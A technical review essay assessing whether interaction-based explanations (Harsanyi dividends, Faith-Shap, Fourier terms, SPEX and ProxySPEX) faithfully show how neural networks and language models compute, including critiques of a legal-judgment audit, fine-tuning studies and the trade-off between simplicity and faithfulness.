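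## Do the extracted interactions show how the network computes its output?

A short list of interactions can reproduce a network's outputs on a thousand masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to regard the interactions as "primitive inference patterns" in the network. That claim needs evidence beyond the match, because different computations can give the same outputs. Zhang's group has tested its method on functions whose interactions it knew in advance, and has checked whether interactions found on one input, or in one network, also appear in others.

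### Tests with a known answer

In 2023 Ren and colleagues extracted interactions from functions such as y = x1·x3 + x3·x4·x5 + x4·x6, where each x is 0 or 1. Each product is an AND interaction, so this function has three true interactions. The researchers compared the true interactions with an equal number of the strongest extracted ones. They scored the match by dividing the number of interactions in both groups by the number in at least one group. If two of the three extracted interactions are correct, for example, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

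They also wrote their own functions, trained five-layer networks to reproduce them, and treated each function's interactions as the true interactions of the network trained on it. The table compares the Harsanyi dividends with two other indices that score sets of variables.

| What the researchers explained | Harsanyi dividends | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index, sets of up to 2 | Shapley-Taylor index, sets of up to 3 |
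|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Functions from an earlier study | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Trained five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| The same with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The dividends were almost certain to score 1.00 on the sums of products, because the dividend of each set is the coefficient of its product. The Shapley-Taylor index, limited to sets of up to two variables, could not have listed x3·x4·x5.

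The scores for trained networks are more informative because they show that small errors in what a network has learned rarely change which interactions come out strongest. But the true answers came from the function, not from inspecting the network. Any network that fits the function perfectly has the same dividends, however it computes its outputs. The test can therefore detect whether a network learned the function badly, but not whether it computes the function in an unexpected way.

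The researchers also chose functions that suit the method. Suppose a network counts how many of its three variables are visible and outputs 1 if at least two are, and 0 otherwise. The AND explanation gives each pair an effect of 1 and all three variables together an effect of −2. These four effects match every output, but the network doesn't check particular pairs or subtract 2. A harder test would use networks whose internal steps researchers already know, including some that count or compare.

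### Do the same interactions recur on other inputs?

If an interaction is a pattern that the network has learned, it should appear on many inputs of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues looked for such patterns in a ResNet-50 that detects eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They hand-marked nine regions, such as the forehead, the left eye and the chin, on each of 50 faces with glasses, so that each variable meant the same thing in every photograph. They also used the nine marked parts of 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects.

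The 100 interactions that were most often salient in each network included, on average, 83.0 percent of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7 percent of those in a motorbike. Nine variables allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so 100 chosen at random would include only about 10 percent of the salient ones.

The dictionary may succeed partly because it is large enough to hold all 90 interactions of orders one and two (nine single variables and 36 pairs, each as AND and as OR). If a network relied mainly on single regions and pairs, the dictionary could cover most of its interactions even if every photograph used different pairs. It would be useful to know how much a dictionary of just those 90, chosen without looking at any data, would cover.

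Two other details probably raise the figures. The researchers seem to have tested the dictionary on the same inputs they built it from. Their measure also ignores signs, so it treats an interaction as the same pattern even if it raises the network's output for "eyeglasses" in one face and lowers it in another.

### Do they recur in other networks?

To test whether interactions generalise, Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. They called an interaction in the first network generalisable if it was also salient in the second, with the same sign. They call the second half the testing set, but it comes from the training images, so the experiment tests generalisation to new photographs from the same source, not to a new kind of data.

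More than 70 percent of the first-order interaction strength generalised, compared with 32.75 percent at order six. Positive effects generalised more than negative ones (42.7 against 31.6 percent). Zhang and colleagues conclude that simple interactions generalise better than complex ones.

Chance alone would produce some of this decline. Ten variables give ten single-variable sets but 210 sets of six. If each network had salient effects for eight of the ten single variables, chosen independently, 80 percent would recur by chance, before checking whether their signs matched. If each network instead had ten salient sets of six, about 5 percent would recur by chance. The 32.75 percent at order six may therefore be the more impressive result.

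An interaction can also fail to recur for reasons other than overfitting. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. To measure overlap, they took the smaller of the two absolute effects for each set, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger ones, so a score of 1 would mean identical strengths. Ordinary training gave scores from 0.25 to 0.60. These were AND interactions with only one exact solution, so the extraction procedure did not cause the differences. Two networks can evidently learn the same task with rather different interactions. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, raised the overlap to between 0.45 and 0.63.

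Chen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from recurrence. They argue that interactions found in several networks are more faithful and that those found in only one may have no clear meaning, so their method extracts explanations from several networks jointly. They write that universal matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness, partly because the division between AND and OR is ambiguous.

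However, a faithful explanation must describe one particular network, including behavior that other networks don't share. Suppose a network detects pneumonia partly from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and a second network, trained elsewhere, does not use the label. The label still changes the first network's output, and a hospital would want to know that. Joint extraction could not leave the effect out entirely, because each explanation must still match its own network, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the effect as noise because the second network lacks it.

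### Sharing across language models

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared interactions in about 15 open language models, from BERT-large to Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they gave both models the same prompt and explained the same next token, chosen because both models ranked it highly. They picked the ten variables at random from the meaningful words in the prompt.

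For each target token, the models had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones tended to be stronger and to involve fewer words. Among the more advanced models, they accounted for 60.99 to 77.46 percent of the prediction score.

That percentage depends on how the researchers treat effects that cancel. They add up the shared and unshared effects separately, then take the absolute value of each sum. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and add up to 3, while the unshared effects are +10 and −9. The absolute values of the sums are 3 and 1, so the shared interactions make up 75 percent of the total. If the researchers took absolute values before adding, the shared interactions would make up only 3 out of 22, or 14 percent.

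Lou and colleagues think the cancelling interactions behave like noise. Many of them may, but their cancellation on the full prompt does not prove it. For example, an effect of +10 and another of −9 could come from different words, and masking one of those words would then greatly change the prediction.

The high percentages also occur between models from different families, so shared ancestry is probably not the whole explanation. It may explain part of the pattern, since one of the advanced models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, was built from a LLaMA model. Lou and colleagues did not test closed or larger models, and they caution that explanations of a single token may not capture reasoning over many steps.

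Shared interactions are good evidence that two models respond similarly to missing words. Any competent model of English should predict "acceleration" more confidently when the input contains both "force" and "mass". But two models could learn that regularity and represent it in entirely different ways.

### An audit of legal judgments

Researchers have used interactions to study prompt sensitivity, network pruning and several other problems. The most detailed application is in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, which looks for bad reasons behind correct legal answers. The study covers four language models, two of them built for law, and five collections of legal cases, with 100 cases for each task.

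In one case, Andy bit Charlie and slightly injured him. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. Legal experts and volunteers marked phrases about Andy's actions as relevant to the judgment on Andy, and phrases about Bob's actions as forbidden. SaulLM, a legal model with 7 billion parameters, correctly gave "Assault" as the judgment on Andy. These are some of the effects on its score:

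| Phrases in the interaction | Type | Effect on "Assault" | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | AND | +0.47 | Relevant |
| "bit" | AND | +0.33 | Relevant |
| "bit" or "slightly injured" | OR | +0.10 | Relevant |
| "death" | AND | −1.04 | Forbidden |
| "with a shovel" | AND | +0.93 | Forbidden |
| "injuring" | AND | +0.19 | Forbidden |

Only 41.5 percent of the total interaction strength counted as reliable. For BAI-Law, a Chinese legal model, the figure was 44.5 percent. Across the study, more than half of the interaction effects were unreliable by this standard. Correct judgments can therefore rest on many problematic reasons, according to the paper.

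This may be too harsh, because the three forbidden effects in the table add up to only +0.08. Each matters when Bob's other actions are masked, but together they barely change the score on the full case. A model that judged Andy correctly could show the same pattern. Suppose it lowers the score for assault by 1 when "death" is visible, because a death suggests a more serious charge. When "with a shovel" is also visible, it attributes the death to Bob and raises the score back by 1. The explanation would contain an effect of −1 for "death" and +1 for the two phrases together. Both effects include forbidden phrases, so the study would count them as unreliable, even though the model had correctly ignored Bob's actions when judging Andy.

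A more direct check would be to mask all four phrases about Bob at once and leave the other six visible. This would show the total effect of those four phrases on the judgment on Andy. The resulting output is one of the 1,024 that the researchers already needed for the extraction.

The study's evidence of occupational bias is more convincing because part of it does not depend on masking. In another case, two men robbed Andy, described as a judge, and SaulLM gave the judgment "Robbery". When the researchers changed his occupation to "a volunteer" or "a programmer", the answer became "Not mentioned", but with "a lawyer" or "a policeman" it remained "Robbery". These inputs are ordinary, unmasked sentences, and a victim's occupation should not decide whether a robbery took place.

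The interactions help show where the occupation mattered. The joint effect of the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation changed from judge to volunteer. The researchers still class this effect as reliable, because their rule accepts any AND interaction that includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. They treat occupation as irrelevant, not forbidden. The percentage of reliable effects can therefore fail to reflect the kind of bias they were looking for.

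### Tracking a model during fine-tuning

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* uses interactions to study why supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) sometimes helps language models and sometimes harms them. The researchers extracted interactions at intervals while fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They sorted the interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, those it preserved throughout, and those that emerged during training.

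Almost none of the removed interactions appeared in a second language model, but in most cases more than half of the preserved ones did, when weighted by strength. The removals came early and later training mainly added complex interactions, so the paper recommends using interactions to decide when to stop training.

These categories depend on a stable extraction procedure. An interaction counts as "preserved" only if it appears at every check. If the procedure misses an interaction once and finds it again later, the interaction counts as newly emerged, although the model may have had it all along. This is a serious possibility, because Chen and colleagues found only 21 percent overlap between two extractions from an unchanged model. Instability alone would not easily explain why few interactions emerged early and many emerged late, which suggests that at least some of the change was real.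 Repeated extractions from a model without fine-tuning would show how much of the change was real.

The paper also tests whether the preserved interactions are enough to predict the next token. It adds up their effects, treats the total as log odds and converts it to a probability. The preserved interactions gave better predictions than the removed ones, but this follows almost inevitably from the earlier finding that the removed effects nearly cancel. Their total is close to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The preserved effects mostly favour the target token, so their total is positive and the probability is above 0.5.

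### Responses to the mask itself

A network is rarely trained on masked inputs, so its output for a masked input may reflect how unusual the input is as well as what information is missing. Researchers calculate every interaction effect from such outputs.

Suppose an image classifier's score drops by 1 whenever one or more of an image's ten blocks are masked. The explanation would then contain a single AND interaction among all ten blocks, with an effect of +1. It would be perfectly sparse and would match the outputs for all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked blocks. A reader would conclude that the network needs all ten blocks to recognise the object, but in a natural photograph any one of them might be enough.

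A milder reaction would be harder to notice. If masking each block lowered the score by 0.1, each block would receive a first-order effect of 0.1. These effects would be simple and positive, and they would recur across images and across any networks that reacted the same way. Tests of recurrence therefore cannot rule out this kind of error.

The objection is that the network's outputs on masked inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary inputs. Ren and colleagues correctly point out that their explanation matches all of these outputs even if the variables depend on one another in the data, but an accurate match doesn't answer the objection.

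A better reply is that researchers can make masking less disruptive. The legal study trained its baseline values for this purpose, and other studies choose baselines meant to represent a state of no information. Leaving the rest of a prompt or image visible also helps. But in an explanation made only of AND interactions, the effect of a single variable is still the difference between the output with all ten variables masked and the output with only that variable visible. So the simplest interactions, which the researchers consider the most reliable, depend on the most heavily altered inputs.

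Edits that produce natural inputs are a useful check. Changing "a judge" to "a volunteer" leaves an ordinary sentence, so an unfamiliar embedding cannot have caused the new answer. For images, researchers could fill a region with a plausible background and see whether the predicted change still occurs.

### Dependence on baselines and variables

The baseline also affects which interactions the explanation contains. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, and the input is 3 and 2. If both baseline values are 0, the only interaction is a joint effect of 6. If both are 1, the starting output is 1, the first number adds 2, the second adds 1, and the pair adds another 2. Both explanations are exact for the same model, but the numbers appear to contribute separately only in the second.

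The choice of baseline complicates comparisons between language models because each model has its own embeddings and so needs a separate baseline. A difference in interactions could then come from the baselines rather than from what the models have learned. Repeating the comparisons with several baselines would show which shared interactions appear with every baseline tested.

The choice of variables has a similar influence. When people select the phrases by hand, as Zhang and colleagues and the legal experts did, the interactions look like sensible phrases partly because those people chose sensible phrases. Lou and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing words at random, but only from meaningful words.

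Leaving the other words visible can also lower the order of the interactions. Suppose a language model relies on a combination of six words in a prompt of 40. If researchers choose ten of the 40 words at random, they will on average include only 1.5 of the six. The rest of the six stay visible in every masked state, so the pattern will usually appear as an interaction of one or two words. The blocks that always stayed visible in the image experiments could have the same effect. The reported dominance of low-order interactions may therefore result partly from the set-up.

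The researchers reply that running every masked state takes so much computation that they are limited to about ten variables. That is a good reason for the limit, but the limit still affects the results.

### Interactions have no location in the network

Most research on the inside of neural networks looks for neurons, features or circuits that perform a task. Zhang and colleagues say their interactions belong to the whole network and not to any neuron. They see this as an advantage because interactions recur across inputs and models in a way that individual neurons do not. They suggest that interactions may be a more fundamental part of what a network represents.

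Finding the same interactions in different networks is weak evidence that they show how the networks compute their outputs. One multiplication table describes two pocket calculators with different chips because it lists only their products and leaves out everything about the chips. Interactions may likewise recur because they describe the networks' outputs and leave out how the networks compute them.

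Zhang and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They concede that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the true function, and they describe it as a projection of the network's patterns onto the space of interactions. On that description, an interaction reliably describes how the output depends on a set of variables, given the baselines and the variables left visible, but it does not describe the steps between input and output.

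The legal study goes beyond this when it argues that the models' preference for low-order interactions challenges the belief that they can reason in long chains. The order of an interaction is the number of phrases it involves, not the number of steps the model takes. A model might need many steps to work out what "slightly injured" implies for a charge of assault, but the interaction would still have order one.

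The interactions' lack of a location in the network matters less for some purposes. An auditor who wants to know whether a victim's occupation affects a judgment can find out without knowing which neurons are responsible. Zhang and colleagues also hope that people will be able to adjust networks at the level of interactions. This is possible in principle, because an interaction's effect is a combination of the network's outputs, which training can change. But the network might learn to behave differently only on masked inputs, so anyone who tried this would have to check that its behavior on ordinary inputs changed too.

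### Who has tested the claims?

The ground-truth tests, the recurrence experiments and the studies of legal judgments and fine-tuning all come from papers that Quanshi Zhang co-wrote. They use a wide range of networks and data, but they share definitions and use similar extraction procedures. A flaw in the procedure could affect all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same results from separate groups would be.

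One researcher on the cross-model study lists an affiliation with SymTrustAI, a company whose diagnostic platform the fine-tuning paper cites as an example of industrial use.

Other groups can check the results because the 2023 and 2024 papers came with public code. Lou and colleagues cite SPEX and ProxySPEX, methods from other researchers that look for sparse interactions in language models. Such methods can help researchers test whether sparsity depends on how the Shanghai group extracts interactions. To test whether a network uses those interactions internally, researchers would instead need to compare the extracted list with a mechanism they have identified inside the network.

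## How much faithfulness must an explanation give up to be simple?

A short explanation loses no accuracy if the model's outputs follow a short formula, but otherwise it can lose almost all of it. The toy model v = x1 + 2·x2·x3 needs only two AND interactions for an exact match. Few networks are that simple, so researchers must decide how much error to accept, which masked states to measure it on, and what kinds of term to use. Each choice changes how much faithfulness a simple explanation appears to give up.

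### Fitting a short explanation near one input

The classic statement of the trade-off is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining any classifier's prediction on one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the best explanation g of a model f as the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures the error of g's predictions, with larger weights π on altered inputs closer to the original. Ω penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

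For text, LIME masks random subsets of the words, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear model with one weight per word. Its penalty on length is zero for explanations of up to K words and infinite for longer ones, so researchers set the maximum length in advance and accept whatever error remains. Zhang's group instead limits the error on each masked state and then makes the effects as small as possible.

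Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not give a faithful explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the classifier on the sampled texts and showing the user that estimate.

A rough explanation can reveal a problem with a model without exactly matching its output on every masked state. One classifier in the LIME paper distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

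The weights π affect the explanation more than one might expect. Here are three additive explanations of the toy model, each with one effect per variable:

| How the fit weights the masked states | Explanation | States matched exactly | Largest error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3 | 0 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Exact on the full and fully masked inputs (Shapley values) | x1 + x2 + x3 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
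| Almost entirely near the full input | −2 + x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | 6 of 8 | 2 | 1 |

The first explanation has the smallest average error but is off by 0.5 on every state. The third is exact on six of the eight states, but its mean squared error is no lower than that of always predicting 1. LIME would approach the third explanation if its weights fell very steeply with distance. The third is better for finding out what happens when one word is missing, while the first is better if words will be masked at random.

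### Limiting the order of interactions

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend this kind of fit from single variables to interactions. They choose a maximum order ℓ and look for the effects E(S) that minimise

Σ μ(T) · (v(T) − Σ E(S))².

The outer sum covers every masked state T, and the inner sum covers every subset S of T with at most ℓ variables. The weight of T is μ(T).

With equal weights and ℓ = 1, each variable's effect is its Banzhaf value, which is the change in output from unmasking it, averaged over all settings of the other variables. Shapley values come from a different weighting, which requires an exact match on the unmasked and fully masked inputs and gives more weight to states close to either. With ten variables, a state with one variable visible has 70 times the weight of a state with five visible. Faith-Shap uses the same weighting for larger ℓ. Tsai and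 colleagues prove that no other index fitted in this way satisfies the natural extensions of Shapley's four axioms.

One of their examples shows how much simplicity an explanation can lose by matching exactly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.2 because the two may not cooperate. A group of five therefore earns 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3, all eleven together earn 0, and a person working alone earns 0.

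With ℓ = 2, Faith-Shap gives each person an effect of 0.95 and each pair an effect of −0.191, close to the values used to build the example. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every person and every pair an effect of zero. It predicts the correct payoff for the full group but wrongly predicts a payoff of 0 for the group of five.

An exact explanation made only of AND interactions is much harder to read because it has 2,036 non-zero effects. It gives each person 0, each pair +1.8, each group of three −3, each group of four +4, and so on up to −11 for all eleven people. Almost all of these effects serve to match the payoff in the eleven masked states where one person works alone. Faith-Shap predicts 0.95 instead of 0 in those states, but with only 66 effects it predicts the payoff to within about 0.17 in the other 2,037.

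Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. A manager choosing a team would probably accept the 66 effects, but they would mislead a freelancer.

A limit on order is a crude way to keep an explanation short. With 100 variables, a limit of three still allows 166,750 sets of one to three variables, far too many to read. The limit also excludes any larger set, even if that set alone determines the output. For example, the alarm that needs all ten switches has only one interaction, but a limit of three excludes it.

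### Error against the number of terms

It is usually more informative to limit the number of effects and let them be of any order. For the toy model, the best explanations made of a constant and AND effects are:

| Effects besides the constant | Best explanation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 2·x2·x3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 0 |

One interaction fits the output here as well as the three separate effects of the additive model. Adding the pair {2,3} to the additive model removes its remaining error and reduces the separate effects of x2 and x3 from 1 to 0.

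Papers should report the whole curve of faithfulness against number of interactions, because a single point doesn't show how much faithfulness a shorter explanation would lose. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reported an average R² of 0.997 with 100 interactions, but a reader can't tell from that whether 20 interactions would have reached 0.99 or only 0.6.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) plots such curves for three models: a breast-cancer classifier and two versions of BERT, one for sentiment and one for multiple-choice questions. Each input had about 20 variables, few enough to run the model on all of the roughly one million masked states. In every case, R² approached 1 with a few thousand AND effects, which is well under 1 percent of the possible effects but still too many for a person to take in.

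Their R² compares the squared error with the outputs' mean square, while the usual R² compares it with the outputs' variance. The two agree when the outputs average zero, which the researchers say they generally ensure. Otherwise, their formula scores constant predictions too highly. On the toy model, always predicting 1 would score 0.5 instead of 0.

### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

All these counts depend on the kinds of term the explanation may contain. Besides AND and OR interactions, a common choice is the Fourier term, which also consists of a set of variables and a number. The number is added when an even number of the set's variables are visible and subtracted when an odd number are. Any table of masked outputs has exactly one Fourier description, just as it has exactly one AND description.

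The two vocabularies can disagree completely about what is simple. Take the parity function of ten variables, which outputs 1 when an even number are visible and −1 when an odd number are. By definition, this is a single Fourier term. To find its AND effects, note that each visible variable multiplies the output by −1, so the function is a product of ten factors:

(1 − 2·x1)(1 − 2·x2) … (1 − 2·x10).

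Multiplying out the brackets produces every possible product of variables, and a product of m variables has the coefficient (−2)^m. All 1,024 AND effects are therefore non-zero, with absolute values from 1 for the empty set to 1,024 for the set of all ten variables.

A function that outputs 1 only when all ten variables are visible is a single AND interaction. In its Fourier description, each of the 1,024 sets has a coefficient of 1/1,024 or −1/1,024.

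| Function | Non-zero AND effects | Non-zero Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten variables | 1,024 | 1 |
| AND of ten variables | 1 | 1,024 |
| Toy model | 2 | 5 |

Accepting some error hardly shortens the explanations in the first two rows. The Fourier terms of the ten-variable AND are all the same size, so an R² of 0.9 requires 921 of them. For parity, any list of AND interactions that omits the interaction among all ten variables has an R² of at most 0, however the effects are fitted.

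Small cases of parity occur in language. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues found that "never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect on BERT's sentiment score, while the two together had a strong positive one. Masking "never" changed the score from 0.98 to −0.96. In an idealised version, the score is 1 with both words or neither, and −1 with only one of them. The Fourier description of this has one term. The AND description has four, with a constant of 1, an effect of −2 for each word and an effect of +4 for the pair, but many readers would find it easier to follow.

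Part of the reason is that every Fourier term contributes to every masked state, with a plus or a minus sign, while an AND interaction contributes only when all of its words are present. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) treats the AND decomposition as the complete account of interactions. It assumes that a pure interaction among some variables should give no score to any other set of variables. Written in Fourier terms, the product x2·x3 fails this test because it also produces terms for x2 alone and x3 alone.

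Fourier terms have better statistical properties than AND effects. If all states are weighted equally, the terms that remain after some are dropped still give the best fit possible with those terms, and the mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. The toy model, for example, has a Fourier term of 0.5 for the pair {2,3}. Dropping it gives exactly the additive fit −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3, which is why that fit is wrong by 0.5 on every state. Fourier coefficients are also less sensitive to noise. With ten variables, independent errors of size σ in the outputs become errors of σ/32 in each Fourier coefficient, compared with 32σ in the AND effect of all ten.

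The choice between Fourier terms and AND effects matters less when interactions involve few variables, because either kind of term, if it has m variables, converts into at most 2^m terms of the other kind, or at most four for a pair. A network with sparse low-order interactions in one vocabulary will therefore look fairly sparse in the other.

### Explaining inputs with hundreds of variables

A 400-word film review has 2^400 masked states, too many to run. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have developed methods that find the large terms from a sample of them. Kang and colleagues (2024) prove that if only K AND effects are non-zero, their algorithm can recover all of them from a number of runs proportional to K·n, or to K·t·log n if no interaction has more than t variables. The proofs assume that the non-zero effects belong to randomly chosen sets and that n is very large.

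The algorithm did not survive contact with real models. A year later, a team with several of the same researchers reported that it fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, switched to Fourier terms. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Build 256 masks by combining eight random patterns, run the model on each, and apply the Fourier formula to the 256 outputs. This gives 256 totals, each of which adds together an enormous number of the original terms. If few terms are large, many totals contain just one large term.
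2. Find the set that each of these terms belongs to. Flip a chosen group of words in all 256 masks, so that visible words become masked and masked words visible, and run the model again. The total changes sign if the group includes an odd number of words from the set, and otherwise stays the same. After enough flips, the pattern of signs identifies the set.
3. Do this with three different families of masks. Subtract each identified term from the totals in the other families, which often leaves another total with only one large term, and repeat.

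Flipping one word at a time would take 400 rounds for the review. SPEX picks the groups with an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy channels, and needs only about 43 rounds. The whole procedure takes roughly 33,000 runs of the model, and the same formula gives about 38,000 for a 1,000-word input. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if many terms are large, because most totals then mix several of them.

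Tests of SPEX used film reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and measured R² on 10,000 random masks for each input. SPEX predicted the outputs up to about 20 percent better than explanations with one score per variable. On a question with 128 sentences of background text, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

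Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model received a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered incorrectly 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which a separate score for each word would not have shown. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

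### Cheaper methods and their assumptions

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The method then extracts the Fourier terms from the trees and keeps the largest.

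About 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full set extracted from the trees, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions. For most of these reviews, that is less than one term per word. This result is some of the best evidence that sparsity does not depend on the Shanghai group's extraction procedure or on having only ten variables.

Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, which fits one weight per variable. On average across datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15 to 25 percent better. These gains are relative, so 20 percent could mean an improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.75 to 0.9. With more runs, the lasso soon stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve. Likewise, an additive explanation of the toy model cannot exceed an R² of 0.75, however much data is used to fit it.

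ProxySPEX relies on a finding that interactions in language models are hierarchical. When a large Fourier term involves several variables, the terms for the same set with one variable removed are usually large too. On 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this was true of more than 80 percent of those smaller sets. But much of this pattern may come from describing the model in Fourier terms. A single AND interaction among five words produces Fourier terms of equal size for all 32 subsets of those words, so a model made of pure AND interactions would look perfectly hierarchical. The finding is still a good reason to use trees, but it is weaker evidence that networks build complex interactions out of simpler ones.

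### What random masks leave out

These studies measure the average match over random masks, which is a much weaker test than universal matching. If each word in a 400-word review has an even chance of being masked, nearly every test mask leaves between 160 and 240 words visible. The full review, or the review with one word missing, has far more words visible than that. A high R² on these masks is therefore weak evidence that the explanation matches the model on the original text.

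This test also barely detects high-order AND interactions. With half the words masked, all ten words in a ten-word interaction stay visible in only one mask out of 1,024. Such an interaction could determine the model's output on the full review yet have almost no effect on R². Some of the sparsity in these results may therefore come from how the researchers sample masks.

The same problem may explain why Butler and colleagues describe SHAP's R² as below 0, which is worse than always predicting the average. Shapley values must add up correctly on the full input, so with half the words visible they predict an output about halfway between the model's outputs on the fully masked and full inputs. If the model's actual output with half the words visible is usually closer to one of those two outputs, the predictions are all off by a similar amount. Changing the constant term would correct most of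 that error.

Both Berkeley studies include a second test that starts from the full input, removes a few variables chosen using each explanation, and measures how much the model's output changes. The variables ProxySPEX found had over 20 percent more influence than those the lasso found. The test is useful for checking whether an explanation found variables that matter on the original text, but not whether the predicted output was right.

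The most recent work in this line, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), aims at a different kind of accuracy. Its method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees on masked outputs. Thies and colleagues object that extracting Fourier terms from deep trees takes so much computation that ProxySPEX has to truncate the terms, and they point out that even exact terms would describe the trees and not the original model. ProxySHAP extracts interaction scores from the trees much faster, and can then estimate what the trees missed from the differences between their predictions and the model's outputs.

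That correction works well for single variables, but for larger sets its random error grows quickly with the number of variables. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 variables. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and another leading method, and it can handle thousands of variables. However, these errors are differences from the true Shapley or Banzhaf scores, and a more accurate score may not predict masked outputs better, since even exact Shapley values can predict them badly.

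Zhang's group is limited to about ten variables. Its paper *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* lists the sparse AND algorithm, SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical ways to handle longer inputs.

### What theory rules out

Some researchers have looked for general limits on simple explanations. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study classifiers that answer yes or no. They ask how deep a decision tree has to be to approximate one, if each question in the tree comes from a fixed collection of simple questions. Provided the collection is not too flexible (in technical terms, it has bounded VC dimension), they prove that exactly one of three things is true:

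1. For some distribution of inputs, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the classifier.
2. Trees can get arbitrarily close on every distribution, but no limit on depth that depends only on the desired accuracy works for all distributions.
3. A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

They illustrate the cases with a classifier that labels points as inside or outside a disc. If the questions can only be about a point's horizontal position, the disc falls under the first case. If they can be about which side of any straight line the point is on, it falls under the second, because a distribution concentrated near the edge needs more and more lines. If no points lie in a thin band around the edge, a polygon that fits in the band exactly separates the points inside the disc from those outside, so the third case applies.

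Surprisingly, under these assumptions the theorem rules out classifiers that need trees whose depth grows slowly as the required accuracy rises. The fixed depth in the third case may still be very large, and the theorem does not provide a way to find the tree.

Bressan and colleagues state that their theory concerns explanations of a whole model. It is almost uninformative when applied to the masked states of one input. A tree that tests each of ten variables can reproduce any yes-or-no output exactly, so the third case always applies, with a depth of at most ten. Such a tree can have 1,024 endpoints, which is just the table of outputs in another form. For single predictions, Bressan and colleagues refer to Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), who look for a short list of conditions that together account for one classification.

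Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures simplicity without choosing a vocabulary, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that calculates a function. His central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise the two would be the same function, and the explanation's short program would also calculate the model. This formalizes Rudin's argument that an exact explanation would replace the model. The theorem does not establish how many inputs the two must disagree on, or by how much.

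The theorem also applies to the table of masked outputs for a single input, which is itself a function. An exact explanation of the table can't be simpler than the table, but the table may be far simpler than the network. For example, a network with billions of parameters could produce the eight outputs of x1 + 2·x2·x3. The theorem therefore allows short explanations that match every masked state, but it doesn't guarantee sparse ones. If a table's outputs were 1,024 digits of e, a short program could print them, but a list of AND interactions that reproduced them would almost certainly need hundreds of effects.

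Rao also compares global explanations, which cover a whole model, with local ones, which only have to be accurate near a given input. He proves that the best local explanation of a given complexity is at least as accurate as the best global one. This follows from the definitions, because a local explanation has fewer inputs to match.

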